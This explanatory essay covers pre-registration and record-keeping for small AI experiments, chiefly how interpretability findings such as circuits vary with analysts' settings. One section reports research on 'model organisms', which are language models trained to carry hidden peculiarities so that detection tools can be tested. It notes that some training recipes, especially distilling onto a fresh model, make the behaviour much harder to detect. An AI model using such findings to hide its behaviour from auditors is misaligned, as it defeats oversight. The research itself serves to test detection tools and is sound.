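# Pre-registration and record-keeping for small-scale AI experiments

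## What a project has to record, and why

Pre-registration means writing down and time-stamping a hypothesis, the method for testing it and the rule for judging the outcome before anyone knows the result. It goes together with keeping a list of everything a project tested, including the settings, model size and outcome, whether or not the result appeared in a paper. Medical journals have required registration of clinical trials since 2004, and psychologists took up the idea in the 2010s. Pre-registration is still unusual in AI research, although the case for it is if anything stronger, because one more experiment on a small neural network may take a few minutes of computing.

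In an invented example, two researchers train a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and come up with 20 hypotheses about how it works inside. They test each hypothesis under six settings, for a total of 120 combinations. They publish the three hypotheses that come out well, each with the setting that showed the effect most clearly, and release their code.

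A reader of the paper can rerun that code. But even if every statement in the paper is true, the reader can't tell that there were 17 other hypotheses, or whether a published effect appeared under all six settings or only one. The reader also can't tell whether the researchers expected the effect, or saw a bump in a plot and then thought of a reason for it. Some of the other 17 hypotheses may have failed in a fair test, some may have failed because of a bug, and for some the researchers may have run out of time. Without a record of what happened to each, the next team to think of one of them starts from nothing.

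*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (Lu, 2026) reports on attempts to shrink language models, mostly small ones, using ideas from physics. The paper describes five ideas at length, but Lu's catalogue holds eighteen concluded studies, seventeen of them negative. The introduction gives the full count because, Lu argues, reporting the failures only in a footnote would recreate the selection effect at issue. The catalogue also lists running times. The four ideas that reached a pilot experiment took between 8 minutes and 3.4 hours each. When experiments are this short, it is easy to run dozens and forget most of them.

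### Basic terms

A hypothesis is a claim about the model that some result could contradict. "Removing layer 3 halves accuracy on two-digit sums" is a hypothesis, but "layer 3 matters for arithmetic" is almost too vague to count as one. A configuration is the full set of choices that fixes one run: model, data, code version, hyperparameters (settings the researcher picks, such as the learning rate), layer, metric, prompt and seed. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights or the order of the data. Changing only the seed can change the result. *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning* (Forde and Paganini, 2019) therefore recommends treating an experimental outcome as a random variable, of which one run is a single draw. A sweep is a set of runs that varies one or more parts of the configuration.

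It matters which of these a team counts. The invented project tested 20 hypotheses or 120 combinations, and someone judging it needs both numbers.

A screen is a first test of a hypothesis that uses few resources, usually a small model and few seeds, to help a team decide whether the idea deserves a fuller test. Screens belong to exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses. Confirmatory work tests a hypothesis that the team fixed in advance, on data the team did not use to find it. In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues call exploratory work "postdiction" and confirmatory work "prediction". They say that science needs both, without ranking them, and that pre-registration exists to make clear which is which. They also point out that a vague prediction can easily become postdiction. For example, a medical researcher might predict that a treatment will "improve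 health", measure five outcomes, find that one improved, and decide afterwards that this was the outcome that mattered.

### What a rerun leaves open

Records can serve three purposes, and researchers use the word "reproducible" for more than one of them.

The narrowest kind of reproducibility is getting the same number again from the same code. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) defines reproducibility this way, as recreating a result with the same data and exactly the same procedure. This requires a team to store the code version, data, configuration and seed behind each published number. It is worth doing, but a rerun also repeats any errors, as *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) points out. Lu ran into this problem. The published analysis of one layer of GPT-2-medium, an older language model, had found that attention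 falls off with distance as a power law in 15 of 16 attention heads (the components that carry information between positions in a text). Rerunning the code would have given 15 again. But on average 84% of the positions behind those curves were later found to be padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length. Without the padding, a power law fits only 4 of the heads best, and a different curve fits the other 12.

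A wider aim is to find out whether the result holds on new data, on another model, or when someone else runs the experiment. This is usually called replicability, which *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) defines as a different team writing its own code and getting qualitatively similar results. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) separates direct replicability, where the new team deliberately varies the implementation but keeps the original design, from conceptual replicability, where it tests the same hypothesis with a new design. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, distinguish rerunning an experiment, which verifies its result, from testing it independently, which verifies its conclusion. Stored code is less useful for replication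 than a clear statement of the hypothesis, what would have counted against it, and the size of model on which it held.

Even published code and a successful replication don't show what else the team tried. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes how such attempts go unreported in studies that treat language models as experimental subjects. Researchers can report results from one company's model without mentioning that they tried two others, or publish one prompt without mentioning the dozens of drafts before it. A patient outsider can rebuild lost code from a good description but can't reconstruct a list of unrecorded attempts, so the team has to record them as it works.

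### Why the number of tests matters

The damage from unreported tests comes down to a short calculation. Let α be the probability that a test passes when there is nothing to find; by convention researchers often set it at 0.05. One such test correctly comes out negative with probability 1 − α. If a team runs m independent tests, and there is nothing to find in any of them, they all come out negative with probability (1 − α)^m. The probability of at least one false positive is therefore

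1 − (1 − α)^m

With α = 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for 5 independent tests and 40% for 10, if every null hypothesis is true. *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* (Jafari and Ansari-Pour, 2018) gives 64% for 20 tests and 99.4% for 100.

If all 20 hypotheses in the invented project were false and the researchers ran one independent test of each, they would get one false positive on average. They would get three or more about 8% of the time, so three successes out of 20 would be some evidence that at least one effect is real. Three successes are much harder to interpret if the reader doesn't know how many hypotheses were tested. These figures assume one test per hypothesis, but the researchers tried six settings for each and kept the best. That raises the chance of a false positive for every hypothesis, and how much depends on how closely the results from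 the six settings agree.

The probability that a published finding is wrong differs from the 64% because it also depends on how many of the hypotheses are true and how reliably the tests detect true ones. If 2 of the 20 are true and the tests always detect them, the other 18 produce 0.9 false positives on average, and a bit under a third of all the positives are false. If none of the 20 is true, every positive is false, even though α and the number of tests are the same.

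Any pass bar, such as "accuracy above 80%", has a false-positive rate, even if the project uses no formal statistics. A team often has little idea what that rate is if it has never tried its method on a negative control, which is a case where a sound method should find nothing, such as an untrained network.

Psychologists have names for three habits that make the real number of tests higher than the reported number. P-hacking is trying one analysis after another until one passes. The "p" is the p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. Bell and Kampman see a machine-learning version in hyperparameter searches that continue until the desired result appears. Selective reporting is publishing the tests that passed and leaving out those that failed. The textbook chapter *False positives, p-hacking and multiple comparisons* uses the term "ghost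 variable" for something that researchers measured but never mentioned. Hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing, is presenting an explanation that came from the data as if it had been the prediction. The invented project may have done all three. It picked the best of six settings and dropped 17 hypotheses, and we can't tell whether the three it published came before or after the results.

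Choices such as the model and the prompt can together change a study's result substantially. Vaccaro simulated a study of anchoring in language models under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices. Anchoring is the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

Nosek and colleagues argue that good intentions don't prevent this, because hindsight makes outcomes look more predictable than they were, and people sincerely misremember what they set out to test. They add that a team that picks its analysis after seeing the data might have picked a different one had the data looked different. Those other analyses count towards the problem although nobody ran them, so a log of runs can't fully remove it. Fixing the analysis before seeing the data is the direct way to avoid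 this.

### A short history of pre-registration

Pre-registration comes from medicine. In the United States, a 1997 law first required registration of trials under the Food and Drug Administration, and the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. In 2004, the editors of leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication. The textbook chapter *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* describes visibility as perhaps the most important gain, because without a registry nobody could tell that an unpublished trial had existed.

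Psychologists began depositing time-stamped plans on public platforms after a run of failed replications. In the best-known count, from 2015, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeat studies did. Some journals went further with registered reports, in which reviewers judge the question and method and accept the paper before the data exist.

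In machine learning, Forde and Paganini argued in 2019 that "explorimentation", their word for poking around to see what happens, is fine in the early stages of research but no substitute for testing a hypothesis. They also backed a workshop on the registered-report model, and one soon took place at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. In NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, the organisers complained that researchers often omit negative results, so other groups unknowingly repeat the same experiments. They asked for papers containing a protocol and no results. The proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), contain 23 papers, and Paganini was one of the editors. A second workshop followed in 2021, and *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) proposed pre-registration for research on language processing.

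This did not become a general norm. In 2026, Vaccaro was still calling on conferences, journals and funders to make pre-registration standard for experiments with AI agents. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a newer idea, registering a study for a model that does not exist yet. A prompt tuned until one model gives the desired answer often fails on another, so the next release serves as a fresh test. The argument for pre-registration in principle is stronger than the evidence that it makes findings more reliable.

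### The interpretability tools

The invented project belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the field's main approaches as a cycle of breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing them. The data are activations, the numbers that the network produces at each layer as it processes an input. Five tools come up often.

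A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that a researcher trains to read a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from the activations at one layer of a network. If the probe works, the information is present at that layer in readable form. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this does not show that the network uses the information.

Activation patching comes closer to showing what the network uses. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces a chosen activation with the one from a different input, and measures how much the output changes. In a well-known case, researchers scrambled the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored activations one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Ablation is a cruder method that sets the activation to zero or to an average.

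A circuit is a subset of the network's components, with the connections between them, that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour. To test a circuit, the researcher disables or replaces everything outside it and checks whether the behaviour persists.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at once. There are typically 16 to 128 times as many features as the activations have dimensions. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on feature activity, and the researcher chooses the penalty's weight.

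A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a network's activations while it runs, to push its output towards some behaviour. Researchers often compute it by taking the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) treats steering as one of the most direct ways to find out whether a feature influences the output or is only correlated with it.

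Each tool adds its own entries to the configuration, such as the layer and labels for a probe, the replacement input for patching, or the strength for a steering vector. For a circuit search, *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) lists eight entries: the search objective, the way of disabling components, the source of the replacement inputs, the metric, the size cut-off, the prompt variant, the seed and the level of detail. The options for these entries all came from published code, and depending on which ones an analyst picks, the same behaviour of the same model can be attributed to its early layers or its late ones.

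## How far interpretability findings depend on the chosen settings

The circuit that an interpretability paper reports depends on choices the analyst made while looking for it, although papers usually present the circuit as a fact about the model. Several research groups have measured how much the circuit changes when those choices change. For one heavily studied behaviour, it changes so much that two careful analysts would disagree about the circuit more often than not.

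### One behaviour, 15,840 analyses

In August 2026 Mahale reported on thousands of analyses of a single behaviour in GPT-2 small, an old 12-layer language model. In this behaviour, called indirect object identification, the model should continue a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the bill to" with "Anna". Researchers have studied it since 2022, and people who build circuit-finding tools often test their tools on it.

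Circuit-finding software treats the model as a graph, here with 32,491 edges (connections between components). It scores each edge by how much the output depends on it and keeps the highest-scoring edges. A specification is one complete set of defensible choices for such an analysis, and a multiverse analysis runs and reports every specification instead of one. Mahale tried seven search objectives (rules for scoring edges), seven ways of disabling components, four sources of replacement inputs, four metrics, three size cut-offs, two prompt variants and five seeds.

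Five of the seven ways of disabling components use a replacement input, which can come from any of four sources. The other two don't use one, so there are 22 options in total. Multiplying these by 7 search objectives, 2 prompt variants, 5 seeds, 4 metrics and 3 cut-offs gives 18,480 specifications. Every run with one of the search objectives crashed because of an error in the software library. Mahale did not fix the error, since the library was part of what the study was testing, and excluding that objective left 15,840 specifications.

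Circuits with hundreds of edges are hard to compare by eye, so Mahale wrote code that turns each circuit into a short statement like one a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. The main version of the statement says whether the circuit is mostly in the early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed in size, so nine statements are possible. Mahale finalized the code and the pass thresholds before the main sweep, and drafted an abstract for either outcome.

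The study rests on two measures. Jaccard overlap compares two circuits, A and B, by dividing the number of edges they share by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If circuit A consists of edges 1, 2, 3 and 4, and circuit B of edges 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share two of the six distinct edges, so their Jaccard similarity J is 1/3. J is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges.

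The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, lead to different statements. Suppose that five specifications produce a statement, and three of them give "early layers" and two give "late layers". There are ten pairs. Three pairs agree on "early" and one agrees on "late", so the other six disagree and the flip rate is 60%. In general, if N specifications produce a statement and n_c of them give statement c, the flip rate is

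F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a circuit and therefore a statement. Their flip rate was 73.2%, against a pre-registered threshold of 20%. With nine statements, the highest possible rate is about 89%, which would occur if all nine were equally common. The most common statement, given by 41.1% of these specifications, placed the behaviour in a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, placed it in a sparse circuit in the late layers. Mahale suggests that a regulator should accept a circuit claim only if a large majority of specifications support it, with a minimum of 80% in the most lenient version of the rule.

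The circuits themselves had little in common, with a median Jaccard overlap of 4% between pairs. At that overlap, two circuits of the median size, 200 edges, would share about 15 edges.

An obvious remedy is for everyone to agree on a setting. Mahale calculated how much disagreement would remain if all analysts made the same choice on one axis and stayed free on the rest:

| Choice that everyone makes the same way | Flip rate that remains |
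|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Way of disabling components | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Size cut-off | 70.7% |
| Source of replacement inputs | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

The choice of metric affects interpretability findings more than any other setting, but most pairs of analysts who agree on the metric still contradict each other. A paper that reports little besides its metric therefore covers less than a fifth of how its findings depend on the chosen settings.

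Much of the disagreement is about circuit size. If the statement mentions only the layers, the flip rate falls to 57.3%, and if the comparison is also restricted to circuits with the same number of edges, it falls to 27.1%. That is probably a fairer figure than 73.2% for how much findings disagree about where in the model something happens, but it averages over very different cases. In a closely related calculation that keeps size in the statement, circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges always led to the same statement, while the flip rate at every smaller size was between 34% and 58%. Researchers generally look for small circuits, because a circuit with 10,000 edges doesn't explain much.

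### Different circuits that do the same job

Circuits that disagree could all be correct, in which case the disagreement would be harmless. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A system copies its input to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit made of A alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and so does a circuit made of B alone. Their Jaccard overlap is zero, even though neither is a mistake. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help, because both have one node. A further experiment would help, such as forcing A to a particular value and watching the output.

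Large networks have plenty of redundancy of this kind, which is a serious reason not to read too much into low overlap. Mahale checked for it by testing whether different circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but two unrelated circuits that are each right about half the time will agree on about half the prompts by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for this, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Here it was 0.015, so the circuits aren't interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

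Mahale's study has several limits that affect how far to trust its headline figure. It covers one model and one task, and a replication on another small language model, Pythia-160m, was registered but had not yet run. The cut-off rule admitted no circuit for 8,279 specifications, so 52.3% of the total were discarded. One metric, comprehensiveness, lost 13 of its 3,960 specifications, while another, sufficiency, lost 3,083. As a result, comprehensiveness supplies 52% of the surviving pool instead of the planned 25%, and a different cut-off rule could have produced a different flip rate. A multiverse also gives every combination of settings the same weight, whereas real analysts tend to keep a library's defaults, so two laboratories might agree more often than two random specifications do.

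### The sample of prompts, the scoring rule and the wording

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) looked for the sources of the instability. They used activation patching to measure the importance of each edge in GPT-2 small exactly on individual inputs. The standard deviation of an edge's score across inputs was often close to half its mean, so an edge that matters a lot for one prompt may matter little for another.

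Exact scoring is slow, so most analysts estimate the scores from gradients. In a comparison by Méloux and colleagues, the fast method's scores often had a standard deviation larger than their mean. The software then averages these noisy scores over a dataset and keeps the top-scoring edges, so a small shift in an average can add or remove an edge and visibly change the circuit.

One study tested how much circuits vary with the data by using the bootstrap, which draws new datasets from the original one with replacement. It did this 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. Across three models and three tasks, the circuits' average Jaccard overlap was 0.56. The overlap was about 0.8 when the study instead used fresh prompts from the same source or paraphrases of the existing ones. Circuits in the two models with a billion parameters were less stable than those in GPT-2 small, so a team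 can't assume that stability in a small model will carry over to a larger one.

Changing hyperparameters while holding the data fixed also changed the circuits. In one billion-parameter model, on the task of predicting a year later than the one in the prompt, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of inputs, so an analyst could not have used the usual quality check to choose between them. On indirect object identification, two circuits shared one edge, an overlap of 0.071. That result deserves less weight, because the circuits had only 6 and 9 edges and disagreed with the full model on most inputs. On a grammar task the overlaps were much higher, between 0.53 and 0.96.

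Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest reporting a circuit as stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. The average in their own bootstrap experiments is well below 0.8.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher replied in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (June 2026) that this variation has several causes and that only some of them are a concern. Part of it comes from a flaw in the scoring rule. The standard rule moves the input in small steps from one prompt to another, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in the activation. Their rule multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step. They prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, their rule always ranks the branches by their true effect, while the standard rule sometimes doesn't. In tests with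 four samples of 1,000 prompts each, the circuits from their rule overlapped at least about as much as those from the standard rule, and often more.

The effect of rewording the prompt is harder to remove, because it reflects a real difference in how the model does the task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that models use different circuits for different phrasings of the same task. In GPT-2 small, the prompt templates for a grammar task fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no overlap, so a circuit averaged over both groups describes neither. This seems at odds with the overlap of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing, perhaps because averaging over datasets that mix several templates hides the difference. Either way, the template belongs in both the run record and the claim, since there may be no single circuit for subject-verb agreement.

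A common measure of a circuit's quality divides the circuit's effect on the output by the full model's effect, so the ratio becomes very large on prompts where the full model's effect is close to zero. One prompt had an error score of 0.27 with a circuit of 31 edges, and about 80 with a larger circuit that should have been better. A researcher who stores only the ratio can't tell such a case from a real failure, so it is safer to store both effects.

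The reply is encouraging because it shows that the number of defensible choices can shrink. Once someone proves that a scoring rule misranks edges, analysts have less excuse for using it. But Mahale's table suggests that settling the search objective alone would lower the 73% flip rate by only about three percentage points, and even with a better scoring rule, analysts would still have to choose a metric and a cut-off.

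Claims about circuits can be tested if they are precise enough. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small recurrent networks on the same task until all were 100% accurate. They looked for the smallest set of units that carries the answer in each network. A set qualified if copying its activations from another input switched the output to that input's answer more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. At a threshold of 95%, some language models that differed only in their training seed needed two attention heads and others needed three.

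The size of "the circuit" depends on both the seed and the threshold. Yet when He and colleagues registered 223 exact claims about seven language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, their experiments confirmed 220 at a fixed error rate, and 89% of those took about as many interventions as they had predicted. A typical claim is that some set of at most three heads carries the answer more than 90% of the time. This is much easier to defend than "these three heads are the circuit" because it includes its threshold and remains true whichever suitable set an analyst finds.

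### Untrained networks and random circuits

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis of the time. Regions of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects evidence that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing and contain no mechanism to find. These methods include probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches. In one demonstration, a probe on the activations of a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an early language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones with better-than-chance accuracy.

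A random network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, so a probe can still recover some information about which words occurred. A researcher who compares a trained network with random guessing and credits the whole difference to training will therefore overstate what training contributed.

A fairer comparison runs the identical analysis on many randomised copies of the network. Let B be the number of copies and k the number that score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is then

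p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05, so even a small project can run the test. Using it on BERT with 100 copies changed the conclusions. Every layer of the trained model beat random guessing at classifying reviews, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the copies.

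Some findings hold up against a stricter baseline. In Pythia-160m, a probe can partly predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. The word embeddings, which are the model's input representations, already explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates before any layer had processed them. Randomised layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers kept it slightly higher than the randomised ones did, and the gap was clear by the last layers. Training added something, but far less than a comparison with random guessing would suggest.

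Mahale's similar comparison for circuits shows how easily a control can mislead. The circuits that the software found had a flip rate of 73.2%, compared with 67.7% for random circuits of matching sizes. The discovered circuits looked less consistent because a random circuit with more than about 1,000 edges touches every component of the model and always leads to the same statement. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the order reversed, with 27.5% for the discovered circuits and 42.3% for the random ones. Circuit discovery finds something real in GPT-2 small, but its findings are not consistent enough for a single specification to be conclusive.

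### The recipe behind a test model

The configuration also includes the model. In one common type of experiment, researchers train a language model to have some peculiarity, called a model organism, and check whether a tool for detecting hidden behaviour reveals it. A tool that succeeds on a model organism may not work on a model that developed an unwanted behaviour without being deliberately trained to have it.

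Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether it matters how a peculiarity is trained into a model. They built 61 test models from two base models of about a billion parameters. Some made false claims about baking cakes, some favoured Italian food, and some brought up submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They used seven training recipes for each peculiarity. Six added the behaviour after the model's normal training, using example conversations, invented documents or pairs of better and worse answers, with or without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh added it during a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a real model would acquire it.

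A model that shows its peculiarity more often is easier to detect, so the researchers tuned the recipes until models with the same peculiarity showed it about equally often. Nearly all were within six percentage points of a reference model. The recipes still differed widely in how easy their models were to detect. Models made with the more realistic recipe were usually among the hardest, but otherwise the ranking of recipes varied with the peculiarity, tool and base model. The researchers had expected mixing in unrelated data to hide the behaviour, but it made one tool clearly less accurate in only two of eight comparisons. It made the tool clearly more accurate in another two and made little difference in the other four.

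The biggest drop came when the researchers added a step and trained a fresh model of the other type on an altered model's answers. The new models behaved much like the altered ones, but a tool that answers questions about a model's activations identified the peculiarity in only 16.3% of cases, compared with 41.1% for the directly trained models.

Szablewski and colleagues found that changing the order of the training data made little difference. They tested this only on the cake models, which were hard to interpret anyway, but the result suggests that the gaps between recipes aren't just training noise. A record should also state what each seed controls, because "robust across five seeds" can mean different things. In this study the seed set the order of the data. In Mahale's study it chose which prompts to sample, and fixing it barely changed the flip rate. In the networks that He and colleagues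 compared, it affected training from the beginning, and the size of the circuit changed.

These were small models with harmless peculiarities, and two models that show a behaviour equally often may differ in other ways. Still, a team that tests its tool on one altered model has tested it on only one training recipe, and may have unknowingly picked an easy one.

### Two explanations of one network

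Researchers studying the same model on the same task can reach different explanations of how the model works. The best-known case is a network with a single hidden layer that learned to combine permutations. It receives two of the 120 possible reorderings of five items and must output the reordering that results from applying one after the other.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) concluded that the network represents each reordering as a matrix and in effect multiplies the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu et al., 2023) recreated the set-up for five and six items and reached a different conclusion. It found that each neuron received only a few distinct input values, which sorted the reorderings into groups called cosets, such as all the reorderings that put item 1 in fifth place. On this account, a neuron fires when a particular item is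 certainly not in a particular place. Five items and five places make 25 such facts, which together are enough to identify the answer.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), which argues for common auditing standards, notes that the papers by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues both passed peer review and looked credible. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found structure that both teams had missed. Each had described part of the same mechanism. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues described shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors among themselves, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions when there are five items. Because the set is finite, a neuron that reads off one direction can receive only a few values, which is the pattern that Stander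 and colleagues saw.

The third team also used a stricter test than plausibility. If an explanation is right, a program should be able to use it to prove that the network is accurate without trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. With the new explanation, such a program ran three times faster than trying every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The team could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. The new explanation is therefore better, but it is still too incomplete to guarantee 95% accuracy for the other 55%.

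Nothing suggests that anyone in this dispute hid a sweep or picked a lucky setting, and pre-registration would probably not have prevented the dispute. The teams measured different quantities in the same kind of network, and each found what its measurement could show. Good records make a dispute like this easier to resolve. Stander and colleagues say they needed extensive effort to work out why the two accounts diverged, even though they could repeat the earlier experiment exactly. Chughtai and colleagues had listed their results for each seed, which shows how much can vary even under a single account. On the related task of adding numbers modulo 113, where the solution uses a handful of wave frequencies, one network used frequencies 16, 30 and 56, while another, trained with a different seed, used 43, 49, 52 and 53.

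### Experiments that only use prompts

Results can also depend on settings in experiments that use only prompts and answers, such as Vaccaro's anchoring simulation. Its 2,430 specifications are all the combinations of nine models from three families, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers.

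For each specification, Vaccaro computed an anchoring index, which is positive if the answers move towards the anchor, negative if they move away from it, and zero if it has no effect. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, but the language models' scores ranged from strongly negative to above 1.0.

Someone who wanted to show that language models share this human bias could choose three models, a prompt and a question from the 2,430 combinations and truthfully report a consistent effect across three model families. This would look like a robustness check to a reader. Someone with the opposite view could choose other combinations and truthfully report no effect.

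Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration, not as a study of whether models are prone to anchoring, and the extremes shouldn't be taken as typical. Running more specifications widens the gap between the highest and lowest results, even if most of them agree. Some of the variation is legitimate, because the five questions and three anchor distances are different experimental conditions, which a sensible study would average over or report separately. But researchers are usually free to choose the model, system prompt and outlier rule, and trying another option takes seconds and costs pennies.

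## Deciding which experiments to pre-register

A careful written plan for a two-minute run can easily take twenty minutes to write, so a team that registered every run would spend most of its time writing plans. But if it registered nothing, it couldn't show that it had predicted any of its results. Most projects need something in between, and the options differ a lot in how much work they take and how much an outsider can check.

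### Four levels of commitment

The option that takes the least work is a private log of every run's configuration and outcome. The log keeps the team from forgetting its failures, so the team can later say how many hypotheses it tested. Outsiders have only the team's word that the log is complete. Software can fill in most of the entries, so logging a run takes a few seconds, plus the time someone spends keeping the log readable. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) hypothesizes that this upkeep is the main obstacle to good records, because one person spends career time on it while most of the benefit goes to others. The paper predicts that AI assistants will shift this burden, since they can maintain ledgers cheaply, but it doesn't measure this.

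The next step up is to save the hypothesis, the test and the pass bar before the run in version control, which stores successive versions of a project's files. This takes a few minutes and stops the team from quietly changing the prediction afterwards, as long as the saved version is stored somewhere the team can't rewrite it unnoticed. It doesn't show that the team saved the prediction before its first run, and a team could save ten predictions and mention only one.

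A public registry such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted makes failed predictions harder to hide, because a third party holds the time-stamped plan and, once the plan is public, anyone can ask what became of it. Filling in the form may take an hour or two, although much of that time goes into decisions the team would have to make anyway. Binney and colleagues (2025), in a guide for brain researchers, call registering a plan this way the lightest-touch kind of pre-registration. Nobody reviews the plan, so it can be vague, and nobody makes the team follow it.

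A registered report adds peer review of the plan before the experiment runs, and the journal promises to publish the result, whatever it is, if the team follows the plan. The team no longer needs a positive result to get a paper, and the referees can catch a design flaw while there is still time to fix it. They can't tell whether the result would hold under a different reasonable design. The team also has to wait weeks or months to run an experiment that may take only a few hours.

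Registration can also force a team to give up its main result. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* registered a confirmatory claim about its own working method and then had to drop it. The paper calls dropping the claim the strongest evidence it can offer for the method, and it is at least a sign that the registration constrained the team.

### Results in psychology and medicine

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis in each article was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. They think that less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both plausibly explain part of the gap. However, teams chose their own format, and some may have chosen a registered report because they doubted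 the hypothesis. The effect of the format itself is therefore probably smaller than the 52-point gap.

The evidence that pre-registration helps without peer review is weaker. When researchers matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones, leaving out registered reports, the share of positive results was almost identical, at 69% and 68%. Effect sizes were somewhat smaller in the registered studies, but the difference could have been due to chance. The registered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and more of them had calculated in advance how many participants they needed. Vaccaro cites this comparison as evidence that registered studies report more null results, but it found almost no difference.

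Kaplan and Irvin compared the share of statistically significant results in large clinical trials before and after 2000, when the main US registry opened. Maziarz (2026), in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, takes their results as evidence that registries have somewhat reduced publication bias, though trials also changed in other ways over those years. Maziarz also describes a study of economics field experiments by Brodeur and colleagues, who concluded that a sufficiently detailed plan can meaningfully reduce p-hacking.

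One reason for the weak results may be that researchers often don't follow their plans. For *A registered report of preregistration practices in studies of electroencephalogram (EEG)*, Clayson, Carbine and colleagues found 385 pre-registered studies and registered reports on the brain's electrical activity, 92 of which had led to published papers, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. Only 15 of those papers (16%) had followed their plans fully. The team scored each paper on eight points, such as sample size, exclusion criteria and statistical method, and on average 60% of what a paper reported matched its registration. Clayson suspects that busy researchers don't bother to report small changes and sees no sign of fraud.

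Older checks in psychology gave similar results. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined 27 studies that had earned a pre-registration badge from a leading journal. Two followed their plans exactly, one disclosed every deviation, and nine disclosed none. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared 459 pre-registrations with the resulting articles and found that 52% of the studies had dropped at least one registered hypothesis, 57% had added one, and 18% had changed the direction of one. Readers therefore learn very little from the word "pre-registered" unless they open the plan.

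### From human participants to neural networks

These percentages are not forecasts for machine learning, but some of their causes apply there too. AI researchers also find positive results easier to publish, and they have even more chances to search for them.

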